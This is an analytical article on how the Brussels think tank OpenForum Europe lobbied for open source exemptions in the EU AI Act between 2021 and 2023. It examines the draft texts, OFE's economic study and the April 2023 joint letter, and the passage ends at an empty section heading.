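# OpenForum Europe and open source in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021–2023

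## What is OpenForum Europe, and what did the AI Act proposal mean for open source?

OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a not-for-profit think tank in Brussels that promotes open source software and open standards in European policy. Software is open source when its licence allows anyone to use, study, change and share it, and developers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence by publishing trained models for others to build on. From April 2021 to December 2023 the European Union negotiated the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, and OFE was among the organisations that wanted it to make more allowance for open source. The first draft contained no rule about open source, and its general definitions did not make clear whether the law applied to open source developers.

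### The organisation and its money

Graham Taylor, Basil Cousins and Robert Blatchford founded OpenForum Europe (OFE) in 2002 to speed up the use of open source software by businesses, consumers and governments. Its interests have since widened. OFE's *About OFE* lists eight main policy topics, including cybersecurity, public procurement and cloud computing, but not artificial intelligence. However, the AI Act was one of seven files that OFE followed in 2022, according to its entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. LobbyFacts reproduces the entry in *OpenForum Europe AISBL (OFE)*.

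AISBL is the Belgian legal form for an international non-profit association. OFE declared that all its members are natural persons, so none are companies or foundations. It declared 11 lobbyists, nine full time, one half time and one quarter time, equivalent to 9.75 full-time posts. OFE was a small organisation, with a total budget of €370,573 for 2021. Spending all of it on those posts would have provided only about €38,000 for each.

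Two European Commission grants, of €33,500 and €32,600, made up about 18% of OFE's 2021 budget. OFE categorised the remaining €304,000 or so only as "Other". There is also no figure for its lobbying spending, which the register has not required since September 2021 from organisations that, like OFE, declare themselves non-commercial.

Companies and foundations join OpenForum Europe (OFE) as "supporters". OFE's *Supporters and partners* describes them as open source foundations, small European firms, global industry players and people from the open source community. Guadagnoli (2022) announced in October 2022 that Linux Foundation Europe had joined. Sony Europe and the software company Nextcloud had joined earlier that year, according to OFE's *Linux Foundation Europe becomes OFE supporter*. Nextcloud described its support as a way of "pushing back to the extensive lobbying of Big Tech", which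 seems slightly at odds with the presence of global industry players among OFE's supporters. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, became a supporter only in February 2024, after the negotiations had ended, though Nummelin Carlberg (2024), in *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*, described the two organisations as long-standing collaborators.

According to OpenForum Europe's *Support OFE*, some supporters give money as long-term partners, while others contribute expertise or joint projects. An organisation named as a supporter has therefore not necessarily given money. Neither the register entry nor the announcements list amounts for individual supporters, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the budget came from companies with their own stake in the AI rules.

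### From proposal to trilogue

The European Commission drafts EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then decide on them as equals. Each first settles its own position. In Parliament, a member called the rapporteur leads the work, and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups. In the Council, national officials negotiate under the government holding the six-month presidency until ministers agree on a common position, called the "general approach". Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues.

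The Commission published its AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021. Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, presented a draft report in April 2022. The Council's text passed through the Portuguese, Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies before ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022). Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal that December.

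### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. It banned unacceptable-risk uses and left minimal-risk uses almost unregulated. For limited-risk uses, it mainly required transparency, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine. Most of the proposal concerned high-risk systems, meaning AI for purposes it listed as risky, including hiring, credit decisions, student assessment, and the running of water and electricity supply.

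The heaviest duties fell on the "provider", roughly the person or body that develops a system and releases it under its own name. Schranz described these duties in a master's thesis on how the draft treated open source. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks throughout the system's life and train it on data of adequate quality. The system had to log its operation, allow human oversight and withstand attack. The provider also had to write extensive technical documentation, supply instructions, pay for a conformity assessment and correct faults afterwards. Fines under the Act could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's annual turnover. A company with a legal department can handle these duties, but a loose group of volunteers with no budget, and perhaps no legal existence, would struggle to produce even the documentation.

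In *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schranz (2023) searched 29 official documents and found no mention of the term "open source" in the 2021 proposal. The first adopted text to use it was a September 2022 opinion of Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. The search excluded drafts that no institution had yet adopted, one of which used the term some months earlier. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) also found no mention of open source in the first draft, in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, a column from inside the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

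The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) did not mention open source, but that did not exempt it. The proposal defined a provider as anyone who developed an AI system "with a view to placing it on the market", whether "for payment or free of charge". "Placing on the market" meant supplying a system in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". The law could therefore cover systems supplied for free, but apparently not those supplied non-commercially. Open source development can be both commercial and non-commercial, since the same project may have unpaid contributors, salaried contributors and a company selling support for it.

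### A volunteer's model in hiring software

Suppose a volunteer trains a language model and publishes it in a public repository under an open source licence. A software company downloads the model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on old job applications. The company then adds an interface and sells the result to employers as a tool that ranks candidates. Lawyers and officials use the term "value chain" for the people and firms involved, from the maker of a part to the user of the finished system. The volunteer's model is an AI component, meaning a part, such as a model, dataset or piece of code, that others can build into a product.

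The company had developed a hiring system and was selling it under its own name, so it was clearly the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet every obligation on Schranz's list. Mozilla (2022) likewise read the draft's Article 28 as placing all the provider's responsibilities on whoever adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose or fine-tuned it. The employer was a "user", with the lighter duties of following the instructions and monitoring the system's operation.

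The volunteer's position depended on two points that the draft left open. The first was whether uploading a model to a public repository was a commercial activity. The natural answer is no for a hobbyist who earned nothing from it, but the answer is less obvious for one who takes donations, does the work on an employer's time, or later sells advice on using the model. The draft had no test for such cases. The second point was whether a bare model was an "AI system" with a purpose of its own. The high-risk duties depended on the intended purpose, meaning the one the provider specified, and the volunteer never specified hiring. Open Future, a group that advocates open digital policy, read the Commission's text as regulating high-risk uses rather than the mere availability of a model, whether development was open or closed. Under that reading, the high-risk duties would not apply to the volunteer.

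Schranz read the proposal more severely: because the definitions covered free supply, open source developers counted as providers and owed the provider's duties, and a platform such as GitHub, where developers share code, counted as a distributor that had to check compliance. This seems to go too far in the volunteer's case. It gives little weight to the words about commercial activity, and a general model with no hiring purpose was not yet a high-risk system when the volunteer uploaded it. The severe reading becomes plausible if the volunteer had instead published a model made for ranking job applicants. Its intended purpose would have been high-risk from the start, and an unpaid hobbyist could have avoided the full list of duties only through the uncertain meaning of "commercial activity".

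Even on the generous reading, the draft left a practical gap. The company had to document the data behind its system, but much of that was the volunteer's data, which the company had never seen. If the volunteer was not a provider, the draft gave the company no evident means of getting the information. It could refuse to use models without good documentation, or guess. Open source advocates worried about the opposite outcome, that developers would face liability for later uses "over which they have no control", as Open Future put it, and would stop publishing. Nobody could measure such an effect before the law was in force, but a cautious developer might withhold a model even without being certain of liability.

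### The Council's general approach

For a year or so, few people pressed the point. Open Future traced the debate to an August 2022 article by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. Large models under open licences also began to appear that summer, notably the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Such models are general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The Commission's scheme sorted AI by intended purpose, so it had no obvious place for them.

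Governments in the Council had begun working on this problem some months earlier. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the French presidency's draft, which member states discussed on 17 May 2022, defined general-purpose AI to include systems released as open source software. The Council of the EU's final version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept this wording, adding open source to the text explicitly in order to cover it. A system could count as general-purpose however its provider released it, "including as open source software".

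If a general-purpose system could be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to it in an adapted form. The Commission would define the adaptations in a further legal act within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The provider would have to keep technical documentation available for ten years and give later providers the information they needed to comply. These duties would apply even to a pre-trained model that someone else would fine-tune.

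A provider could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not apply if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider who learned of misuse had to act against it. Small and medium-sized enterprises also had an exception.

The Council's text left open, as the Commission's had, whether the volunteer's upload of the language model counted as a commercial activity. If it did, the volunteer now had duties that the 2021 text had not clearly imposed, because a language model can end up in hiring software, and the company would have gained a right to the information it lacked. The volunteer could try to avoid these duties by writing "not for high-risk uses" in the model's documentation. But an open source licence by definition lets people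 use the software for any purpose, and a warning that contradicts the licence may not look like a serious exclusion. Open Future thought that the newer Open RAIL licences, which do restrict uses, might meet the condition, but questioned how anyone would enforce them. It also pointed out that none of the Council's exceptions covered open source as such.

The research exclusion helped laboratories more than people who published their models. The Act would not apply to a system built and put into use for the sole purpose of scientific research, or to research and development on AI, including research by companies working towards a product. A university group could therefore train and test a model without any duties under the Act. But according to the preamble, the Act would apply once a system resulting from the research went on the market or into service. Anyone can use an openly licensed model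 for any purpose, so its developers would have struggled to claim that research was its sole purpose. A further clause exempted people using AI in a personal, non-professional way from the obligations of users, but it did not exempt amateurs from the obligations of providers.

Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs had instead proposed, in its September 2022 opinion, to keep open source systems outside the Act until someone supplied them for payment, including payment for technical support, or used them for a high-risk purpose. The duties would then have fallen mainly on whoever had put the system on the market, with the original developer helping to supply some of the information. Parliament's negotiators drafted their own exemption in March 2023, and OFE and its co-signatories asked them to widen it.

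## What did OpenForum Europe do during the negotiations?

Before it signed the joint letter of April 2023, OFE's visible work on the AI Act consisted mainly of research and events.

### Consultations

No reply from OpenForum Europe (OFE) to the Commission's 2021 feedback round on the AI Act, or reaction to the Council's general approach, has been found, though either may exist. OFE's work on earlier laws is better documented. In September 2019, OFE and the Free Software Foundation Europe held a meeting of open source groups and EU policymakers. Participants discussed how to protect the exclusion for open source sharing platforms in the EU's Copyright Directive, an exclusion that OFE said "we achieved". They also recommended that EU institutions consult open source communities while preparing laws, to reduce the risk of unintended consequences. OFE made much the same complaint about the AI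 Act in 2023.

In 2020 the Commission consulted on the Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal content. OpenForum Europe (OFE) argued in its submission, *European software developers and users rely on open source software development platforms*, that platforms for software developers were "often at much lower risk" than general-purpose ones, and asked for rules that reflected this. It accepted that any platform should normally tell users when it removes their content and let them appeal. But it warned that detailed reporting duties could be too burdensome for smaller platforms, which might have to build new tools to count their removals.

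This argument applies only partly to the AI Act. A code repository probably attracts less illegal content than a social network, but the AI Act dealt with what people do with a model after they download it, and even a well-run repository can host a model that ends up in hiring software. The point about smaller platforms also did not describe GitHub, which has a copy of OFE's submission on its website and counted 83 million developers worldwide by 2022.

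### The economic study

OFE's most widely quoted contribution was an estimate that open source software had an impact of €65–95 billion on the EU economy in 2018. It comes from *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a study of the economic effects of open source that OFE and Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, carried out for the Commission. Three of the study's seven authors had held Parliament access badges for OFE, including OFE's chief executive, Sachiko Muto. One of the two Commission grants that OFE declared for 2021 carries the study's reference number.

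Blind and colleagues had no good data on companies' use of open source software, so they counted contributions to GitHub from 2000 to 2018, assuming that those who contribute code also use it. They counted both contributors and "commits", or saved changes to code. They added these counts to a standard production function, an equation that explains a country's output by its capital, workforce and technical knowledge. The equation also accounted for patents and research spending.

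Across the EU, a 10% rise in commits was associated with 0.4% more GDP, and a 10% rise in contributors with 0.6% more (elasticities of 0.04 and 0.06). EU GDP in 2018 was about €15,900 billion, so these increases equal roughly €64 billion and €95 billion, the ends of the published range.

The €65–95 billion range is thus the estimated effect of 10% more contributions, not the total value of open source. Blind and colleagues treated a 10% increase as roughly the growth from 2017 to 2018. The model cannot estimate the total value, because an elasticity describes modest changes around the present level, and removing open source entirely would be a large change. *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2022), a summary for OFE, equated the 0.4–0.6% with the €65–95 billion. But the European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) gave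 the euro figure as the existing benefit and the percentages as a further gain from 10% more contributions. OpenForum Europe went further and counted the same estimate twice, writing that such an increase would add €100 billion, "more than doubling the value of OSS for the EU".

There are also reasons to doubt the estimate itself. In the regression that produced the 0.04, a 10% rise in the rest of the world's research spending was associated with a fall of about 9% in a country's GDP. Blind and colleagues attributed this to stronger foreign competition, but an effect that large is hard to believe and suggests that the model partly captured unrelated trends. A country's own commits were also associated with slightly lower GDP, and other countries' commits with higher GDP. The researchers' explanation is that a country pays for its own developers, while everyone can use the code for free. This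 is plausible and fits the idea of open source as a public good, but it makes the euro figure a weak guide to what Europe gains from its own developers.

The estimate covered software as a whole, without separating out AI, and its data ended in 2018, before the large open models of 2022. A separate chapter covered AI but didn't estimate its value. Blind and colleagues argued there that open code lets outsiders check an algorithm for errors and bias, but added that transparency often requires trustworthy data as well. They recommended funding for open source AI developers, explicit attention to open source in future EU AI strategies, and clearer rules on the liability of individual developers. In its *Open Source Impact Study*, OpenForum Europe presented the recommendations as a call to include open source in major policy frameworks, and named the AI Act as one of them.

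The figure appeared in a legislative text a year after the Commission published the study. On 5 September 2022 Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs adopted its opinion on the AI Act by 17 votes to one, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). Voss, a German conservative, drafted the opinion, which contained the exemption for unpaid open source systems. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, supported the exemption with the €65–95 billion figure, attributing it to "research by the European Commission". The Commission had commissioned the study but not conducted it, and the study carried a notice that it reflected only its authors' views. The committee then reasoned that open source AI providers should be able to follow the same economic model. That may be right, but an estimate for ordinary software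 does not establish it. It is also unclear whether OFE suggested the passage or the committee found the figure itself.

### The October 2022 meeting

On 25 October 2022 OFE held a two-hour meeting on the Act in Brussels. OpenForum Europe's *Making the AI Act Work* (2022) lists one panel on technical standards and one on open source development. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament and shadow rapporteur on the Act, was to open the meeting. The other announced speakers included Peter Cihon of GitHub, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face and Kai Zenner, the head of Voss's office. The list also included speakers from IBM, the German digital industry association Bitkom and the European committee writing AI standards.

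OFE's own position appears only in its short description of the panels. It wrote that open source communities were developing good practices for responsible AI that could inform compliance with the Act, and that the Act "presents challenges to developers building open source AI components and systems". It did not propose an amendment. The guests spoke for their own organisations or political offices, so their views are not evidence of OFE's position. But OFE chose whom to invite, and industry was heavily represented. No announced speaker came from a consumer or civil rights group, or appeared as a volunteer developer.

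GitHub had published detailed demands five days earlier. The company, which belongs to Microsoft, argued in GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022) that the Act should regulate finished AI systems and not the code from which people build them. A trained model does nothing until someone adds software to run it and an interface to use it. GitHub therefore wanted a recital stating that models "incapable of producing outputs directly" were not AI systems. Its other requests were to:

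- make clear that code-sharing platforms were not "distributors" with duties under the Act
- extend the research exemption to the sharing of open source code and models
- delete the Council's rule extending the general-purpose duties to pre-trained models
- recognise open source explicitly, building on the Legal Affairs Committee's text.

GitHub accepted that the Act should apply once someone put an open model into a high-risk system, even without payment. But it wanted the original developer to have no duty to cooperate with the company that did so. In the hiring example, the volunteer would not have had to help, and the software company would still have lacked information about the training data. GitHub argued that liability law would push companies to choose well-documented models, but the law it had in mind, the AI Liability Directive, was only a proposal. The difference between a model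 and a system can also be small in practice, since a programmer can often run a published model with a few lines of code and free software.

### The February 2023 summit

OFE's annual policy summit, on 3 February 2023, covered open source policy broadly, including public procurement, funding and the car industry. The programme, OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023* (2023), mentioned the AI Act only in the description of a 40-minute panel on unintended consequences in lawmaking. That description contains OFE's plainest criticism of the Act before the joint letter. OFE wrote that the Copyright Directive, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a proposed law on the security of digital products, had "created unintended regulatory risk" for open source software, but did not cite a clause that caused the risk. It also asked whether open source experts had a responsibility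 to engage with policymakers earlier, which was a fair question because the Commission had proposed the AI Act almost two years before.

GitHub and the Eclipse Foundation were the summit's two gold sponsors. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, gave a speech. His prepared remarks, GitHub's *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, included the statement that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act". He argued that the companies shipping products should carry the burden of compliance, because open source developers are often volunteers without budgets or legal departments. He also cited OFE's study, saying that open source contributed up to €95 billion to the EU's GDP.

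Dohmke's best-known example does not fit this description of developers very well. He praised the image generator Stable Diffusion, which researchers in Munich developed with support from two companies and which cost more than €500,000 to train. Volunteers may have improved it afterwards, but its makers were not coding in their spare time. An exemption for everyone who publishes under an open licence would cover both spare-time developers and funded teams like this one. His request was also simpler than the position in GitHub's paper, which had kept open source within the Act when it formed part of a high-risk system.

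Dohmke spoke for GitHub, but others at the summit evidently shared his view of who should bear the burden. One takeaway in Linaker's (2023) *Summary from the EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023* was that rules should target companies that sell products based on open source, not the people who maintain the code for free. Neither the speech nor the summary shows that OFE had adopted a detailed position on the AI Act by then.

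### Badges and meetings

OFE staff had regular access to Parliament's buildings throughout the negotiations. LobbyFacts lists the badge holders and dates, and the following badges covered some part of the period.

| Badge holder | Dates of access |
|---|---|
| Giulia Guadagnoli | 22 April 2021 to 22 April 2022 |
| Astor Nummelin Carlberg | 24 September 2021 to 24 September 2022; 16 March 2023 to 16 March 2024 |
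| Axel Thévenet | 24 June 2022 to 31 May 2023; 5 July to 1 December 2023 |
| Ciarán O'Riordan | 21 April to 21 October 2023; 7 December 2023 to 27 March 2024 |

At least one person held a badge for OFE at all times from the day after the Commission published its proposal, and three did for parts of 2023. But OFE had held badges since 2012, so these don't indicate a special effort on AI. A badge also doesn't show whom its holder met or what they discussed. The Sched conference biography of Nummelin Carlberg, OFE's former executive director, mentions "legislative work within the European Parliament" on the AI Act but gives no details.

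There is no known declared meeting between OFE and a member of Parliament about the Act, but this is weak evidence that none took place. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*, members logged almost as many meetings in under two years from June 2024 as in the whole previous term, because Parliament had tightened its rules. Members also record the same organisation under different names, so a search for the official name can miss meetings.

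The Commission's records list six high-level meetings with OFE, from December 2014 to February 2019. Five were with the staff of Andrus Ansip, then the vice-president responsible for the digital single market, and one was with the head of the Commission's IT department. The subjects included standards, copyright and procurement. None concerned the AI Act, which was proposed more than two years after the last meeting. However, according to LobbyFacts, the data covered only commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general until 2025, so conversations with the officials who worked on a law's text would not appear. OFE had working contacts at that level, since the Commission's cloud and software unit had managed OFE's economic study. The records also don't cover meetings with national officials in the Council.

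### Several laws at once

OFE later wrote that the open source field had to divide its policy resources between the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, which sets out who pays when a product causes harm. According to OFE, the field was also working on the Data Act, the Digital Markets Act and others, and had to build ways of sharing the work at the same time. This account appeared in OFE's post about O'Riordan's webinars on the first three laws. OpenChain's *Webinar EU AI Act* (2024) dates the AI session to 28 May 2024, after the negotiations had ended.

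A keynote at the open source conference SFSCon in 2023 named nine pieces of EU legislation that affected open source, plus standards policy. If OFE had assigned all 9.75 of its declared posts to the seven files it named for 2022, each file would have had fewer than one and a half people, with nobody left to organise events or do research. The AI Act was not obviously the most urgent file. The Cyber Resilience Act applied to software far beyond AI, and Trust-IT Services, which reported on the February 2023 summit, singled it out as the law that caused special concern there.

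## What did it ask Parliament for in April 2023, and how strong was the case?

On 14 April 2023 OFE and seven other organisations wrote to four members of Parliament, asking for a wider open source exemption before a vote that the signatories expected on 26 April. The recipients were the co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache; Sergey Lagodinsky, the Green shadow rapporteur, who was on the programme of OFE's October 2022 meeting; and Axel Voss, who had drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion. The other signatories were GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit groups that publish AI models and datasets, and Creative Commons writes open licences.

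The full letter is in Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*. The letter is a joint text, so nobody can credit a particular sentence to OFE. Its examples come from EleutherAI, LAION and Hugging Face. It does not describe OFE's work, though the signatories repeated the €65–95 billion estimate from OFE's study.

### The draft exemption of 23 March

The signatories attached the exemption as it stood on 23 March. It covered "free and open source AI components", meaning software, models and data under open source licences. The Act would not apply to these components unless a provider placed them on the market or put them into service as part of a high-risk system or a system under Title II (banned uses) or Title IV (uses with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfakes). The final sentence excluded general-purpose models from the exemption and left them to a new Article 28b.

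In the signatories' summary, the Act would still cover three categories of open source AI:

- all commercially deployed systems
- systems put into service that were high-risk, banned or under Title IV
- all general-purpose systems.

The draft did not clearly support the entry on commercial systems. The signatories seem to have read "placed on the market" as standing alone, so that any commercial supply ended the exemption. But the phrase "as part of a high-risk AI system" can also apply to "placed on the market". On that reading, a company could supply a component commercially and keep the exemption, as long as the component was not part of a regulated system. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean read Parliament's almost identical later text this way.

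The draft was more helpful on what counted as commercial. Developing a component in public, or sharing it in an open repository, was not placing it on the market. Charging for the component might be a commercial activity, except between very small firms. Other possible commercial activities were charging for technical support, running a platform that earned money from other services, and using personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility and interoperability. This settled much of what the Commission had left open for the volunteer whose language model ends up in hiring software. Uploading the model was not commercial, but selling advice on it might be. The draft still had no rule on donations or on work done on an employer's time.

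Another clause freed component developers from duties towards firms that used their work, so a volunteer would not have to help a company that made hiring software comply. The draft only encouraged developers to publish documentation such as model cards and data cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

### The one deletion

The signatories asked Parliament to strike the sentence that excluded general-purpose models from the open source exemption. They accepted rules for commercially deployed and high-risk systems, called much of the exemption's scope "well-reasoned", and agreed that general-purpose AI needed careful scrutiny. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) described the request as a clarification, but the deletion would have reversed the rule for the models that mattered most.

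| Case | March draft | With the sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer publishes a model that identifies plants | Exempt | Exempt |
| A volunteer publishes a general language model | Article 28b, unless repository sharing fell outside it | Exempt |
| A company sells a hiring tool that uses the language model | High-risk duties | High-risk duties |
| A company publishes a general language model and sells support for it | Article 28b | Depends on the reading of "placed on the market" |

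Article 28b was still changing. In mid-March the rapporteurs proposed that providers of general-purpose AI submit to external audits, look for biases in their training data and document any risks they could not reduce (Meyer 2023, *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*). In a later version, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high risk foundation*, Parliament called these systems "foundation models" and also required their providers to run a quality management system, keep technical documentation for ten years and register the model in an EU database. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of a company's turnover.

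### Research and the 2,464 registrations

The signatories' main example was Pythia, a set of language models that EleutherAI had just published for researchers. They wrote that EleutherAI had released 154 models for each of 16 architectures, and that Article 28b would therefore require nearly 2,500 registrations. The product is 2,464, but most people would not count these as different models.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates, which made 16 models with eight architectures. They saved 154 copies, or "checkpoints", of each model: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps until the end at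 step 143,000. Of the 2,464 copies, the 16 saved before training would not have met the rapporteurs' definition of general-purpose AI, which required training "on broad data at scale".

The law probably would not have required a registration for each checkpoint. The later version of Article 28b obliged a provider to "register that foundation model" but did not define when a saved copy becomes a new model. Biderman and colleagues themselves counted 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, and a regulator would probably have counted them the same way.

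The number might even have been zero. In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller pointed out a contradiction in the text that Parliament's committees adopted in May. Article 28b applied to models under open source licences, but a recital, already in the March draft, stated that sharing components in open repositories was not placing them on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Stability AI, which publishes such models, made this objection in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. The plausible answers therefore ranged from zero to 2,464, with 16 the most natural, and the signatories chose the highest.

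They could have made a better argument about the other duties in Article 28b, since registration was probably one of the lighter ones. The later version also required providers to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability and safety, and to test for them with independent experts. Pythia's developers had deliberately put consistency between sizes ahead of performance, and early checkpoints are useful to researchers because they do not yet perform well. A non-profit would have had to work out what level of performance was appropriate for a model saved after 512 steps, which is hard to determine, or publish only finished models.

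EleutherAI might have relied on an exclusion for research instead. A recital in the amendments published by the European Parliament (2024) excluded systems made solely for scientific research. Pythia fits that description well, but its licence allows any use, including commercial use, so it would have met the same difficulty as under the Council's research exclusion.

The signatories' claim that LAION would be "similarly impacted" is less convincing. They described LAION's contribution as a very large dataset of images and text. The draft treated data as an AI component, and the sentence they wanted to delete excluded only models from the exemption, so LAION's dataset was already exempt, though its models were not.

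### Who answers for a model that others use

The signatories also linked to Alex Engler's August 2022 Brookings article on the Council's draft, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. Engler argued that developers of open general-purpose models would face legal risk because regulators in different member states might interpret the developers' duties differently. He also argued that if a deployed model led to a disaster, the company that deployed it might try to shift the blame by suing its developers.

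Engler thought the Council's exceptions would not remove this risk. The exclusion for research was of little use to developers who wanted people to use their work, and nobody can prevent misuse of a model that strangers have already downloaded. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive not to release models at all. Engler thought it better to regulate a model once someone used it for a risky purpose such as hiring, which the Act did anyway.

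Lawsuits were a real but speculative danger. Engler gave no example of such a suit, and wrote only that one was not hard to imagine. The AI Act let authorities fine providers, but national law and any contract would decide whether the hiring software company could sue the volunteer. Open source licences normally disclaim warranties, which would make the company's case harder. But the Act could have strengthened that case indirectly. If it required the volunteer to analyse the model's risks and the volunteer had not done so, the company's lawyers could have cited that breach.

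A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for injured people to claim compensation. Bradley-Schmieg (2022), writing on a Wikimedia mailing list, took it to cover only high-risk AI. But the proposal included a presumption of causality, which would have let a court presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output, and a recital extended this presumption to some systems that were not high-risk. It was therefore unclear whether the volunteer's general model would be exempt from the presumption.

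By March 2023 Parliament's draft had partly met Engler's concern. The clause freeing developers from duties to downstream firms had no exception for general-purpose models, so even an excluded model's developer apparently owed those firms no help. Article 28b would still have imposed duties enforced by public authorities. Deleting the sentence would have removed those duties, and with them one possible basis for a claim, but not ordinary liability for negligence.

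The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) went further in *EU: Proposed liability rules will harm Free Software*, proposing to move liability from developers to those who deploy the software and to make those who profit significantly from it responsible for compliance. FSFE mainly discussed the Cyber Resilience Act but meant the principle to cover the AI Act too. It also wanted to replace the "commercial activity" test used in the March draft, because a small project may earn a little money while a large company deploys free software without paying for it.

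That is a fairer test than asking whether the volunteer once charged for advice. It suits AI models less well than ordinary software, where a company that finds a fault can usually read the code and repair it. The hiring software company can test the volunteer's model, but it cannot tell what was in the training data from the model's parameters, so FSFE's rule would make it responsible for something it might have no means of checking.

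### What outsiders can learn from open models

Some people on the open source side had doubts about Engler's case. Tarkowski (2022), Open Future's director of strategy, wrote on the Wikimedia list that Engler had shown why open models were valuable but not why they should go unregulated, beyond the general claim that regulation stifles innovation. This was slightly unfair, as Engler had also argued that the Act would catch risky uses anyway. But Tarkowski was right to ask which features of open source development solve the problems the law was meant to address. He also saw reasons for stronger governance of open source AI, though not necessarily through regulation, and his organisation signed the letter six months later.

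The signatories answered that open models let academics, regulators and the public examine what AI can do and where it fails. Engler had made the same point by comparing open models with those that companies offer only through an interface. Outsiders can send such a model a question and read the reply, but they cannot look inside it.

Pythia is good evidence for this. Biderman and colleagues took saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns made feminine. This reduced gender bias on a test chosen for the purpose. They also found that a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether a model memorised it. Neither experiment would have been possible without control of the training data and its order. Others have since used the checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ran all 154 from a very small model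 later added to Pythia to trace how the model's parts learned to handle words with several meanings. Some of the study's models ran on a laptop.

But Pythia was unusual. Biderman and colleagues described it as the only public set of language models that spanned a wide range of sizes, were all trained on the same data in the same order, and had publicly available data and checkpoints. The draft exemption required only an open licence, so a company could have qualified by publishing a finished model while keeping its training data secret. Outsiders could still have tested that model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they could not have repeated the pronoun experiment.

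Scrutiny alone also does not fix flaws. A researcher may find that the volunteer's model associates certain names with poor job performance, but the volunteer has no duty to correct it, and companies may keep using copies they downloaded earlier. The argument shows that a law should avoid discouraging open release, but not that openness can replace testing before release.

### Flaws at the source

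The most serious objection to the deletion was that a flaw in a popular model reaches every product that uses it. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, made the point in economic terms, arguing that the law should place a duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Correcting an error once in the original model costs less than correcting it a thousand times in the products. Hacker was commenting on the December deal, but the reasoning applies equally to the April request.

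*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), a brief that Open Future dated to the same day as the letter, had made a similar argument. It said that general-purpose models can reproduce hate speech and private information, and that developers of individual applications cannot effectively remove these risks. Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, signed the brief, and Hugging Face had signed the letter. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the brief did not discuss open source separately, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But the brief called for duties at the development stage, and the deletion would have removed those duties for open models.

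Openness partly answers this argument, because one company can correct a fault in an open model and publish the corrected version for the other 999. The pronoun experiment suggests that retraining only the last part of a model can help, though EleutherAI's own researchers did it, with all the data and code available. Who can deal with a fault most easily also depends on the fault. The volunteer is best placed to find private addresses in the training data, while the hiring software company is best placed to find bias from its own old job applications.

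Hacker played down the cost of compliance, citing an estimate of about 1% of development costs for advanced models. That estimate concerned models such as ChatGPT, whose makers have large budgets, so it is weak evidence of the cost to a group of volunteers. Hacker's proposed limits would not have applied to Pythia. He wanted minimum standards for open models that took around 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and a ban on open release from about 10²³, because users can strip the safety features from a model they have downloaded. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per unit of training text). A threshold could therefore have exempted the signatories' main example without exempting every open model.

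### The firm downstream

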